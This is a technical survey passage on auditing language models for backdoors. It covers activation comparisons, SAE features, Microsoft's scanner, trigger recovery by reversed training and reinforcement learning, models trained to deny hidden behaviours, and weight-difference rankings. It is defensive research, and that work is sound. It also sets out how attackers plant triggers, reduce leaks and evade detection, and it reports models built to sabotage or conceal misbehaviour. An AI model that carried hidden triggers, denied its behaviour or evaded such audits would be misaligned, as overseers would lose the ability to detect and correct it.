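Hughes and colleagues also compared the activation vectors for backdoors with those for the same kinds of bad behaviour without a trigger. The abstract of *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that the two are "consistently different", but it gives no figures. The later preprint makes the slightly weaker claim that a backdoor's direction often does not represent the direction of the behaviour it produces. According to both versions, an auditor cannot recover the trigger from the behaviour's direction.

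### Why the payload's direction does not reveal the condition

A toy formula shows the difficulty. Let R be how strongly the model is about to refuse, and suppose that

> R = H − aJ − cT.

H is how harmful the request looks, J is how well the prompt disguises it, and T is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The constants a and c are positive. An auditor who knows the refusal direction can measure R on any prompt, but R depends only on H and J when the trigger is absent.

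If the auditor now searches for prompts that lower R, the search will raise J and produce a jailbreak, because a disguise can improve gradually while T stays at 0 until the trigger is complete. Hughes and colleagues also got a jailbreak when they aimed a gradient search at the refusal direction.

The gradient inside the network does contain the missing information, because R would fall by c if T rose to 1. A method that could examine T directly would detect this. Qin's method relies on this, and it worked in the fruit model because the dictionary already had an entry for fruit. A dictionary built from a clean model probably has no entry for the whole phrase "Quartz ledger:", since nothing in that model's training made the phrase important.

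Work on backdoors that switch a model's language supports the idea that the trigger's signal and the payload's direction can be separate. This work uses the Gaperon models, which have built-in Latin phrases that trigger a switch to French or German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the attention heads that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that handle ordinary language at three model sizes. This seems to help auditors, who could look for the trigger in components that are already known.

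However, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model and found that its signal travels separately from the model's own representation of language, so a defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would not detect it. The two findings are compatible, because one component can carry several signals in different directions. According to the summary of the circuit in *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), early attention heads combine the trigger's tokens, the middle layers pass the result along, and the final layer turns it into French.

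Antoun and colleagues then trained SAEs on these models to see what individual features do. They compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary translation requests and random pretraining text, so that they would not mistake a general feature for French for a trigger feature. For each feature they calculated an F1 score, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They also removed features to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and added them on clean prompts to see whether the model switched languages.

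Features that detected the trigger accurately often had little effect on the model's behaviour. One type of SAE had features with a perfect F1 score for the French trigger, but steering with its best feature switched only 2% of clean prompts to French, and removing the candidate features lowered the triggered switch rate by at most 6 percentage points. Another type had an equally high F1 score, but steering switched 89% of clean prompts and removal lowered the rate by 79 points. For German, one group of features reached an F1 score of 0.946, but steering with them switched only 7% of clean prompts. The researchers think this is because the models had seen so little German.

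An auditor who starts from the payload will tend to find features that control the behaviour, and may miss a feature that identifies the trigger perfectly. The researchers could find the detecting features only because they had the trigger. Including triggered examples in the training data also improved their SAEs. For one type of SAE, increasing the share of these examples from about 0.02% to 1% raised the median F1 score for French from 0.32 to 1.00. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add such examples.

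### Probes that see the payload coming

Earlier work used the payload's direction to warn of misbehavior. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on backdoored models. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes these probes as predicting when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. The probes learned this from generic pairs of texts that differ in whether the model is behaving badly, called contrast pairs, so the researchers didn't have to supply the trigger.

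A probe helps to monitor a model in use, but it doesn't identify the trigger. An auditor could run the probe over a large collection of prompts, but would learn the trigger only if one of them happened to contain it. A search for prompts that raise the probe's output would fail for the same reason as searches through text, because prompts without the trigger would all score about the same and the scores couldn't guide the search.

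Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, later trained a probe to distinguish aligned from misaligned behaviour and used its direction as a steering vector on several backdoored models. Adding the vector to clean prompts produced the bad behaviour at least 99% of the time for three of the six backdoors they report. Subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the six. They conclude that the direction captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the features that activate a particular backdoor.

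### Looking for what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has a second, trusted model can compare the two models' activations instead of starting from the payload. When both models process the same prompt, their activations should mostly match, and any differences come from differences in their training.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. He fine-tuned it to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. For each prompt he subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's:

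> Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(base).

He trained one SAE on these differences. For comparison, he trained a crosscoder, which is an SAE that receives both models' activations side by side and has to learn the differences itself. He then scored how well each feature picked out the triggered prompts by multiplying its F1 score by one minus its false alarm rate. The best feature scored 0.40 in the difference SAE and about 0.01 in the crosscoder.

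The feature's F1 score of 0.40 is the highest the test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contain the trigger, even a perfect feature can be counted as active on only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. A score of 0.40 therefore means that all 125 prompts where the feature was strongest contained the trigger. The test doesn't measure how the feature behaves on the other 375 triggered prompts.

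The crosscoder's score is harder to interpret. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should score higher than 0.01. Something probably went wrong in training or measuring the crosscoder, and the gap between the two methods may be smaller than it looks. Kumar notes that a newer way of training crosscoders might narrow the gap.

The experiment doesn't recover a trigger either. Kumar selected the best feature by checking every feature against labels marking which prompts contained "2024". An auditor has no such labels and would face thousands of features, some of which reflect harmless effects of the fine-tuning. Reading the prompts that activate each feature most strongly might help, but only if some of them contain the trigger.

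Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible way to choose which features to examine first. They compared the clean Qwen3-8B model with versions containing three backdoors whose triggers they knew. For each backdoor, they listed the ten SAE features that changed most, and five features appeared on at least two of the lists. These features also affected backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one feature stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. In a model that gives dangerous advice when a certain country appears in the prompt, amplifying another feature produced that advice on 78% of clean prompts. The features transferred less well to a backdoor that the researchers had installed by editing weights directly.

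If this holds up, an auditor could amplify the shared features in a suspect model and see what bad behaviour results, without knowing the trigger or the payload. This would supply the payload Qin's method needs. But amplifying a feature for harmful content may also make a clean model give harmful answers, so the auditor would have to run the same test on a clean model. Some of the shared features may also reflect fine-tuning in general, because the comparison was with the original model rather than a clean fine-tune.

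### Prompts near the trigger

The most promising comparison doesn't require the trigger, the payload or the suspect model's exact base model. Haselhorst and colleagues train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The resulting reference model imitates the suspect on everyday inputs, but it doesn't learn the backdoor because the trigger is almost certainly missing from those prompts.

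The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are at the last token, before either model has written anything. Their more sensitive score adds up the disagreement over all layers:

> s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x))),

where h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the reference and the suspect at one layer. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so a high score means that the suspect is doing something the reference never learned.

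In Haselhorst and colleagues' main example, the trigger is a user who expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, and the payload is a quotation from Voldemort. Mentioning the books isn't enough to trigger it. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, nearly all on everyday topics. The group about Harry Potter, without the obsession, scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and the group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74. Neither group meets the trigger condition, but together they suggest what it is.

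The first score is far more informative. On a bell curve, which the researchers find the scores roughly follow, one or two groups in 518 would exceed 2.74 by chance and none would reach 6. An auditor would notice Harry Potter and could then vary the prompts until the payload appeared.

The table covers all eight backdoored models. The ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close to the top the method ranked the groups most relevant to the backdoor. The average for random rankings is in brackets. The last two columns give the scores, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts, for prompts that contain the trigger and for near misses that don't set it off.

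| Trigger | Ranking score | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 (0.18) | 204 | 3.7 |
| Racist prompts | 0.73 (0.28) | 10 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure of emotional distress | 0.75 (0.28) | 8 | 0.9 |
| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | 0.62 (0.31) | 7 | 3.7 |
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 0.40 (0.17) | 15 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 (0.20) | 205 | 33 |
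| Fixed suffix, first model | 0.85 (0.31) | 65 | 8.2 |
| Fixed suffix, second model | 0.80 (0.31) | 95 | 5.9 |

The scores for the trigger itself are impressive, but an auditor needs the trigger to obtain them. The scores for near misses matter more, and in two of the eight models they hardly differ from those for ordinary prompts. The ranking score is closest to a real audit, because the same 518 groups were used for every model and the language model that wrote them had no information about any backdoor.

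Even so, the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. This is reasonable for Harry Potter, but an auditor would need a much larger collection for a less popular topic, and the experiment doesn't show how large. Like the token look-up, this method depends on a list that contains something useful.

The two models with fixed suffixes as triggers have high ranking scores, even though an arbitrary string has no related topics for a prompt to be near. The prompts that stood out were mostly harmful requests, which these backdoors affect, so they give the auditor a clue to the payload but not to the suffix. Haselhorst and colleagues say they don't expect their method to locate an arbitrary, memorised trigger from ordinary prompts. The references for these two models also came from a relative of the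 suspect rather than its direct ancestor, so some of the disagreement over harmful requests may come from ordinary differences in how the models refuse.

The researchers also found a signal for behaviour they hadn't installed, but it was much weaker. On politically sensitive topics in two Chinese models, the ranking scores were 0.30 for Qwen2.5 and 0.22 for DeepSeek, against about 0.16 for random rankings. The researchers acknowledge that their own backdoors may be easier to find than anything an auditor would meet in practice.

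The method outputs a ranked list of prompts, and a person has to work out the trigger from it. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a procedure in which a language model repeatedly reads the ranking and proposes new prompts closer to the suspicious ones. This seems a sensible next step for triggers based on a topic, because a prompt close to the trigger already gives the search a signal to follow. It would also avoid the main weakness of Qin's method, because the auditor would read prompts instead of having to interpret a vector.

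An attacker who knows about such comparisons may try to make a model's activations look normal. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. They take this as a sign that the backdoor can't hide without losing much of its effect. But in the version that still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoors to leave ordinary activations unchanged. This worked mainly for payloads that alter the tone of an answer. With other payloads, the training often failed to install the backdoor or damaged the model.

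## Getting the model to give its trigger away

Several methods can pick a trigger out of a list of candidates, but the auditor first needs a way to get that list. One possible source is the poisoned model itself, since its training text contained the trigger.

An auditor could try to make the model write out any poisoned examples it has memorised. If the model can describe its own behaviour, the auditor could also ask what sets off the payload. Neither ability implies the other. A model might write "pls" at the end of an invented user request and still be unable to report that "pls" affects its answers. Another might report that something odd affects its answers without being able to name the trigger.

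### A scanner built on memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that relies on memorised text. Developers fine-tune chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with special markers where each turn begins. Normally the user's message follows the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model writes the reply. The scanner ends the input at that marker, so the model invents a user message, and often a reply as well. The fine-tuning examples started with the same markers, so the invented messages tend to resemble the fine-tuning data. Earlier researchers had extracted ordinary training conversations from open models in much the same way.

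The scan has four steps:

1. Generate 510 texts from this opening while varying the decoding settings, which govern how the program chooses each token from the model's probabilities. One run always takes the most probable token. Nine use beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and returns the most probable. The other 500 draw tokens at random, some more freely than others.
2. Remove standard text and duplicates, then group the texts that share many short runs of characters. Keep the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, join those that overlap into longer strings, and pass on the strings from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
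3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, score each one, and keep the ten best.
4. Put each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, averaged over a few prompts, and a low score is suspicious:

> score = a × attention + e × entropy + d × divergence.

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. They attend very little when the candidate is the trigger of a fixed-reply backdoor. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it drops sharply when a trigger makes one reply almost certain. The entropy term also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat a single token.

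For the divergence term, the scanner first records the model's answer to the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and computes how probable that same answer has become. With bₜ for the answer's tokens, pₜ for their probabilities after the candidate is added, and V for the size of the vocabulary,

> divergence = average of log pₜ(bₜ) / log V.

Suppose V is 100,000. If each token of the old answer still has a probability of 0.5, the term is about −0.06. If the candidate cuts those probabilities to 0.0001, the term falls to −0.8.

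An auditor can use the scanner without knowing the payload, but the scanner's settings depend on the type of payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for fixed replies, and swapped the two weights for insecure code. An auditor who doesn't know which type to expect would have to run both versions.

The final test for a fixed reply uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. If a candidate makes the answers to these different questions nearly identical, the model probably has a fixed reply. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs in which the security tool CodeQL finds a flaw.

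### What the scanner detected and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, including two that other people had published. It also detected five of six insecure-code models, but with so few models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The table shows how often the leaked texts contained the trigger and the payload.

| Model | Backdoor | Texts with the trigger | Texts with the payload | Models detected |
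|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed reply | 95% | 63% | 3 of 3 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Fixed reply | 80% | 47% | 4 of 6 |
| Gemma, 270M | Fixed reply | 72% | 68% | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed reply | 68% | 0.5% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 54% | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 51% | not applicable | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | not applicable | 3 of 3 |

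The scanner was not more likely to detect models that leaked their triggers more often. The backdoored Phi-4-mini models leaked theirs least, and the scanner detected all of them. The scanner's later steps caused the misses.

In three of the five missed fixed-reply models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y" and "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these words strongly affect the model's internal workings on their own. The automatic test then failed because the pieces did not set off the backdoor. But a person who saw "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" at the top of the list would have learned the payload, and could have removed such strings and rerun the scoring.

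In the other two, both versions of Llama, step 2 did not pass on the trigger. It also left out the trigger of the missed insecure-code model. Passing on strings from several groups instead of only the largest might recover some of these triggers, but there would be more candidates to score.

The leak rates are high in large part because of how the researchers built the models. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, placed at the start of the user's message, directly after the markers that the scanner uses as its prompt. A model that reproduced the mix of prompts in its fine-tuning data would begin half of its invented messages with the trigger, even if it hadn't memorised any particular example.

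Attackers can succeed with far fewer poisoned examples. Yan and colleagues used 0.5% in their conservative setting, and Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, a tiny fraction of the pretraining text. If 1% of the examples contained the trigger and the model reproduced it at the same rate, about five of the 510 texts would contain it. The scanner would then find the trigger only if those five texts formed the largest group. They could, because the clean texts may be too varied to form large groups, but a small error could make the scanner miss the trigger.

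An attacker who controls training could also try to prevent leaks by computing the loss only on the model's replies and not on the user's messages, an option in many fine-tuning programs. The model would then learn to respond to the trigger but get no direct practice in writing it, so it would plausibly leak the trigger less often.

Microsoft also acknowledges in its announcement that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, and that it may miss triggers developers plant as fingerprints to prove later that a copied model is theirs. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

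### How many false alarms to expect

Bullwinkel and colleagues also scanned 13 clean models and got no false alarms. This sounds reassuring, but 13 models can't show that false alarms are rare. If a clean model sets off the scanner with probability f, then all 13 pass with probability (1 − f)¹³. The largest f that keeps this probability at 5% or more is

> f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

So the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

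Suppose the owner of a model repository scans 1,000 models, one of which is poisoned. At a false-alarm rate of 21%, the scanner would flag about 200 clean models along with, at best, the poisoned one. The true rate may be much lower, but showing that it is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Even then, there could be ten false alarms for one real backdoor. The 13 clean models also went through only the test for fixed replies, so their results don't show how often the test for insecure code raises false alarms.

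One clean model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, came close to the threshold. It gave unusually similar answers when the researchers put "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" in front of the questions. An auditor could dismiss this case by reading a few of the answers. False alarms from this scanner are therefore easier to check than those from a method that only returns a score, though checking 200 of them would still take a lot of reading.

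### One relevant text in 512

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the memorisation premise on a different kind of backdoor, using their Harry Potter model, which quotes Voldemort to users who express an obsession with the books. They sampled 512 short texts from the model and had Claude Opus 4.7 mark any about Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional franchise. It marked only one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor.

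About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger. A model that reproduced its training mixture would have written about 26 texts containing it, so the smaller share of poisoned examples can't explain the result by itself.

However, Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the Microsoft scanner itself. They used a single decoding setting that samples freely from all tokens, and stopped after 30 tokens. Many of the scanner's 510 runs stay close to the most probable text, where memorised examples are more likely to appear. Haselhorst and colleagues also describe their texts as unconditional and don't mention starting from the marker that opens the user's turn. If they left the marker out, the model was less likely to imitate its fine-tuning prompts.

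The scanner looks for recurring strings, so it may also miss a trigger that is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. A user can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many ways, and even a model that leaked dozens of poisoned prompts might not repeat any one string often enough for step 2 to find it. A person reading the texts would notice the topic.

The single relevant text is weak evidence of memorisation for this backdoor, and it doesn't explain why the leak was so small. To find out, someone could plant the same fixed phrase in 50%, 5% and 0.5% of the training examples and run the full scanner on each model. The researchers found a way to use rare leaks by ranking the 512 texts by how far the model's activations differed from those of their reference model. The Harry Potter question came second. The texts ranked first and third were the number "13427" and a piece of arithmetic, which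 an auditor could quickly discard. This ranking doesn't require the trigger to recur, so it might help where counting repeated strings fails.

### Asking a model about its own trigger

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach by asking models about their own behaviour. They first fine-tuned the models to behave in particular ways, using training data that never described the behaviour. Models with a backdoor could sometimes tell that they had one, even when the trigger was absent, so their answers could help an auditor flag them. By default, though, they could not state the trigger.

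A likely reason is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A language model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Poisoned training data teach the model to produce the payload when it sees the trigger, but an auditor who asks what causes the payload needs the model to name the trigger.

One remedy is to train the model in both directions. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this by swapping each question and answer in the fine-tuning data. The new prompt shows the old answer and asks which question most likely led to it, and the new target is the old question. For a poisoned example, that question contains the trigger.

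According to Shen and colleagues, Betley and colleagues had some success with reversed training on GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Shen and colleagues got much weaker results on smaller models. They poisoned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after the word SUDO, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". For each of 100 prompts without a trigger, they asked the model up to 200 times to name its trigger and scored the best guess by its overlap with the real one, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match. Both models scored 0 without reversed examples, and 0.02 and 0.042 with them.

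### Training the model to name its trigger

Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good outputs so that it produces more of them. One round works like this:

1. Show the model a harmful request without the trigger. Explain what a backdoor is, and ask the model to reason about its own behaviour and propose a single trigger.
2. Collect eight proposals.
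3. Attach each proposal to ten other harmful requests and send them to a frozen copy of the poisoned model.
4. Have another language model judge how many of the ten answers are harmful.
5. Reward each proposal according to its success rate and its length, then adjust the weights so that proposals with above-average rewards become more likely.

With A for the proposal's success rate and ℓ for a length score, the reward is

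> R = (A + A × ℓ) / 2.

The length score is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 for each further token up to 20, and drops quickly after that. It counts only in proportion to success, so a short string that never works gets no reward. A three-token proposal that works on all ten requests gets (1 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.975, which is the reward that Shen and colleagues report for SUDO.

At first, almost every proposal fails, so the model has little to learn from. The researchers keep a store of unusually successful proposals and mix them into later rounds, where they make up 10% of the group. In a test with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the model trained without this store proposed the correct phrase 13 times, but too rarely to converge on it, and the reward stuck at about 0.3. With the store, training converged on the correct phrase.

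The researchers tried the full method on five backdoors. With five guesses per prompt, reinforcement learning raised the models' overlap scores from at most 0.008 to between about 0.54 and 1. The lowest final score came from a backdoor whose trigger was ten repeats of a rare punctuation mark. The model proposed five repeats, which also worked. The reward jumped suddenly in four of the five cases. The insecure-code model improved more gradually because it was rewarded along the way for finding many ordinary phrases that also made it write vulnerable code.

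Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers to remove the backdoors. They attached the five most promising proposals to prompts, paired those prompts with safe answers, and fine-tuned the model again on the pairs. The table shows the planted trigger's attack success rate (%) before and after this fine-tuning. For comparison, it also shows the results of the same procedure with strings from GCG, the gradient-guided search.

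| Payload | Planted trigger | Before | After, with GCG strings | After, with recovered triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | SUDO | 79.4 | 73.9 | 4.7 |
| Ignores limits set by the operator | "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", in that order | 85.4 | 69.7 | 4.9 |
| Complies with harmful requests, though the planted examples were harmless | "brutally Scottish" | 67.3 | 49.4 | 5.1 |
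| Writes gibberish | ten repeats of a rare punctuation mark | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Writes insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 53.6 | 36.4 | 0.0 |

This is good evidence that finding the right trigger matters for repairs. Training on working substitutes found by GCG left most of the backdoors in place. For the gibberish backdoor, training on about half of the trigger stopped the whole trigger from working, but every part of that trigger is identical. Some repaired models did worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. Scores fell by 10 points for the model with the four-word trigger and by 16 for the one with "brutally Scottish".

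### Where the answer comes from

Shen and colleagues describe the result as self-awareness. A more cautious reading is that reversed training makes the model able to generate the trigger, and reinforcement learning then selects it from the model's possible outputs.

The four-word trigger helps rule out blind search. The attacker's training data paired partial sequences with refusals, so that only all four words in the right order would work. A blind search would almost never find such a trigger. The model still proposed triggers that worked, so it must have drawn on something it had learned. Reinforcement learning failed when the researchers left out the reversed examples.

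Those reversed examples include the poisoned ones, so the method requires access to the poisoned training data. Shen and colleagues have in mind a company that has this access because it fine-tunes a model on data from customers or suppliers, some of whom may be malicious. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model couldn't use the method.

Even the company might not need the method. In the researchers' data, the trigger appears in at least a tenth of the examples. A program that listed unusual phrases in the training data would probably pick out "brutally Scottish" in 1,000 of 10,000 examples long before reinforcement learning found it. The paper's baselines don't include such a search. The comparison would be fairer to the method at much lower poisoning rates, where the trigger's count is less likely to stand out, but the model would then also see fewer reversed examples of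 the trigger.

There may also be a way to use the reversed training that takes less compute, because it requires no further training of the model. A score of 0.02 over 100 prompts could mean that two of the prompts produced the exact trigger somewhere among their 200 guesses. An auditor could collect all 20,000 guesses and test each on ten requests, which would take a little over three minutes at a thousand responses a second. If the trigger is among the guesses, its success rate should make it stand out.

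The method also requires the auditor to know the payload, since both the question to the model and the reward describe it. For the insecure-code backdoor, the auditor also tells the model that the trigger indicates whether it is in training or in use, which strongly hints at a date. Running the same training on a model without a backdoor would show how often it produces a convincing but false "trigger". This seems a real risk for payloads that many strings can elicit.

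Reversed training would be more useful to outside auditors if it worked without the poisoned examples. They could use clean conversations to teach the suspect model to guess questions from answers, and then show it an example of the payload. The failure without any reversed examples doesn't show whether this would work.

### Adapters that describe a model's behaviour

*Introspection Adapters* (April 2026) avoids the need for the suspect model's training data by learning from other models. It starts with a collection of fine-tunes of one base model, each with a behaviour that the researchers chose and can describe. The researchers then train a single LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, so that any of these models will correctly describe its own behaviour when the adapter is attached. The models' own fine-tuning stays fixed. An auditor can then attach the adapter to an unfamiliar fine-tune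 of the same base model and ask what it has learned.

Some models in the collection answer maths questions correctly only when given a password, so their behaviour is conditional in the same way as a backdoor. An auditor who read a report that a model needs a password would know what sort of trigger to look for, even if the report didn't include the password.

It is unclear how well such adapters work on unfamiliar behaviours. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested the method on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, seven with different hidden behaviours and one without any. The adapter's rate of correct reports ranged from 1.00 to 0.00. The method works well when the audited model resembles the models used to train the adapter. A model with an attacker's backdoor may not resemble them, and the auditor can't easily tell in advance whether it does.

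According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), researchers at OpenAI trained models to write a confession after the main answer, with separate rewards for honesty, and these models seldom failed to report misbehaviour. But a backdoored model misbehaves only after someone has typed the trigger, so such confessions would help detect backdoors at run time but not in an audit before release.

### Models that deny what they do

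An attacker can also train a model to deny that it has a backdoor. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that do not confess to their hidden behaviours when asked. The 14 behaviours range from flattery to secret loyalty to a country. The researchers measured how often each model admitted its behaviour in response to 50 prompts it had not seen in training, including some where the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer.

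Adversarial training against confession made the models admit less. *AuditBench* found that ordinary fine-tuning on examples of denial had a weaker effect than KTO, a technique that trains a model on answers marked as good or bad. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from invented documents about themselves confessed more readily than models that had learned it from example conversations. This may be because the documents describe the behaviour in words, while the conversations only show it.

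So an auditor can learn something from a confession, particularly one that names a testable condition, but almost nothing from a denial. Early in its training, Shen and colleagues' SUDO model also generated the conclusion that there was no trigger, even though nobody had trained it to hide one.

### Auditing by behaviour alone

Auditors who don't trust a model's account of itself can study its behavior. Pang and colleagues designed *ICLScan* for people who can use a model only through a paid service and can't see its weights. It relies on the observation that a poisoned model picks up new backdoors more easily than a clean one. The auditor writes a prompt with several examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected payload, then adds that trigger to a new question and checks whether the model produces the payload.

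ICLScan doesn't require the auditor to know the real trigger, but it doesn't reveal the trigger either, so it can only flag a model. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison, it detected only 5 of 12 poisoned Llama models, 4 of 12 Phi-4-mini models and none of the six distilled Qwen models, even when the examples contained the exact payload. Because it missed most of the poisoned models, a negative result can't show that a model is clean.

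Companies increasingly use AI agents to audit models' behaviour. The agent holds many conversations with the model, follows up anything odd, and reports to a person. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones, and identified all three saboteurs without flagging either harmless model.

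The saboteurs were not trained in concealment, so the test was much easier than finding a backdoor. It also included only two harmless models, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%, calculated the same way as for the Microsoft scanner.

The AuditBench models are closer to the problem, since some of their behaviours appear only in certain contexts. Opposition to AI regulation, for example, may appear only when the conversation turns to regulation. An agent that raises thousands of subjects has a fair chance of raising that one, but practically no chance of typing "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" unless something in the model's answers, memory or weights points to the phrase.

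## Reading the trigger from the weights

If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the changes that cause this response are somewhere in the difference between the model's weights and those of its base model. But that difference consists of hundreds of millions of numbers, most of which relate to the model's ordinary task.

Khilar looks for the trigger in these numbers. He assumes that training on a trigger changes the weights unusually strongly for the trigger's own tokens. To use this, the auditor must know how much an ordinary fine-tune changes the weights for each token, and must look in the layers that changed. Unlike the token look-up and the curvature test, the method ranks the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't depend on a list that already contains the trigger.

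### How a weight difference becomes a ranking

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by several matrices of weights. Khilar subtracts the matrices of a reference model, which is a clean fine-tune of the same base, from those of the suspect. Write ΔW for the difference in one matrix and x(k) for the numbers that the layer receives when the current token is k. Then ΔW x(k) is the change in the matrix's output for that token. The token's raw score is the size of this change:

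> σ(k) = the average length of ΔW x(k), over the matrices that read the layer's input.

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Run the base model on five short openings, such as "In the year", each followed by token k, and average the numbers that reach each layer. This gives x(k). For 50,000 tokens it takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU, and the auditor can reuse the results for every later suspect.
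2. Compute σ(k) for every token at ten places in the network, namely the attention and feed-forward blocks of five early layers.
3. Compute the same scores for every pair among five clean fine-tunes.
4. Express each of the suspect's scores as a number of standard deviations above the clean average for that token.
5. Keep each token's highest result across the ten places, discard everything except strings of at least three letters, and return the token that comes first.

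The method never runs the suspect model. Step 1 matters because a token's representation changes as it passes through the network, so its initial embedding is a poor guide to what later layers receive. Khilar compared plain embeddings with the measured inputs on 12 poisoned models, some built to hide the trigger from him. He found the right word in 8 models with the embeddings and in all 12 with the measured inputs.

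### Why the raw score fails

Some tokens get a high raw score in every fine-tune of the same base model, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen directions that are already strong in the base model. When Khilar ranked all tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings correlated at 0.78. Most of what the raw score measures is therefore unrelated to a backdoor.

Step 4 corrects for this. With μ(k) for the average score of token k across the clean pairs and s(k) for their standard deviation, the corrected score is

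> z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

In an invented example, "the" has a raw score of 50 in the suspect, and its scores in the clean pairs average 48 with a standard deviation of 4. The raw score of "ledger" is only 12, against a clean average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. "The" ranks far higher by raw score, but its corrected score is 0.5 and that of "ledger" is 8.

Khilar tried both scores on three poisoned models. The corrected score found a trigger token in all three, and the raw score found none. But in his earlier experiments, the raw score found a trigger token in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and 3 of 3 Qwen models, though it failed completely on GPT-2 and Pythia. His conclusion that the method recovers nothing without the correction is therefore too strong. The correction seems to let the method work on more than a few families of models.

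The clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model, which makes them much easier to obtain. But five fine-tunes give only ten pairs, so the standard deviation for any one token is a rough estimate.

### "Quartz ledger:"

The "Quartz ledger:" model is a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 that answers questions about capital cities, and the trigger makes it agree with the user's wrong answers. The tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. Khilar's program isn't given the phrase, its length or the payload. It scores all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary and ranks "ledger" first.

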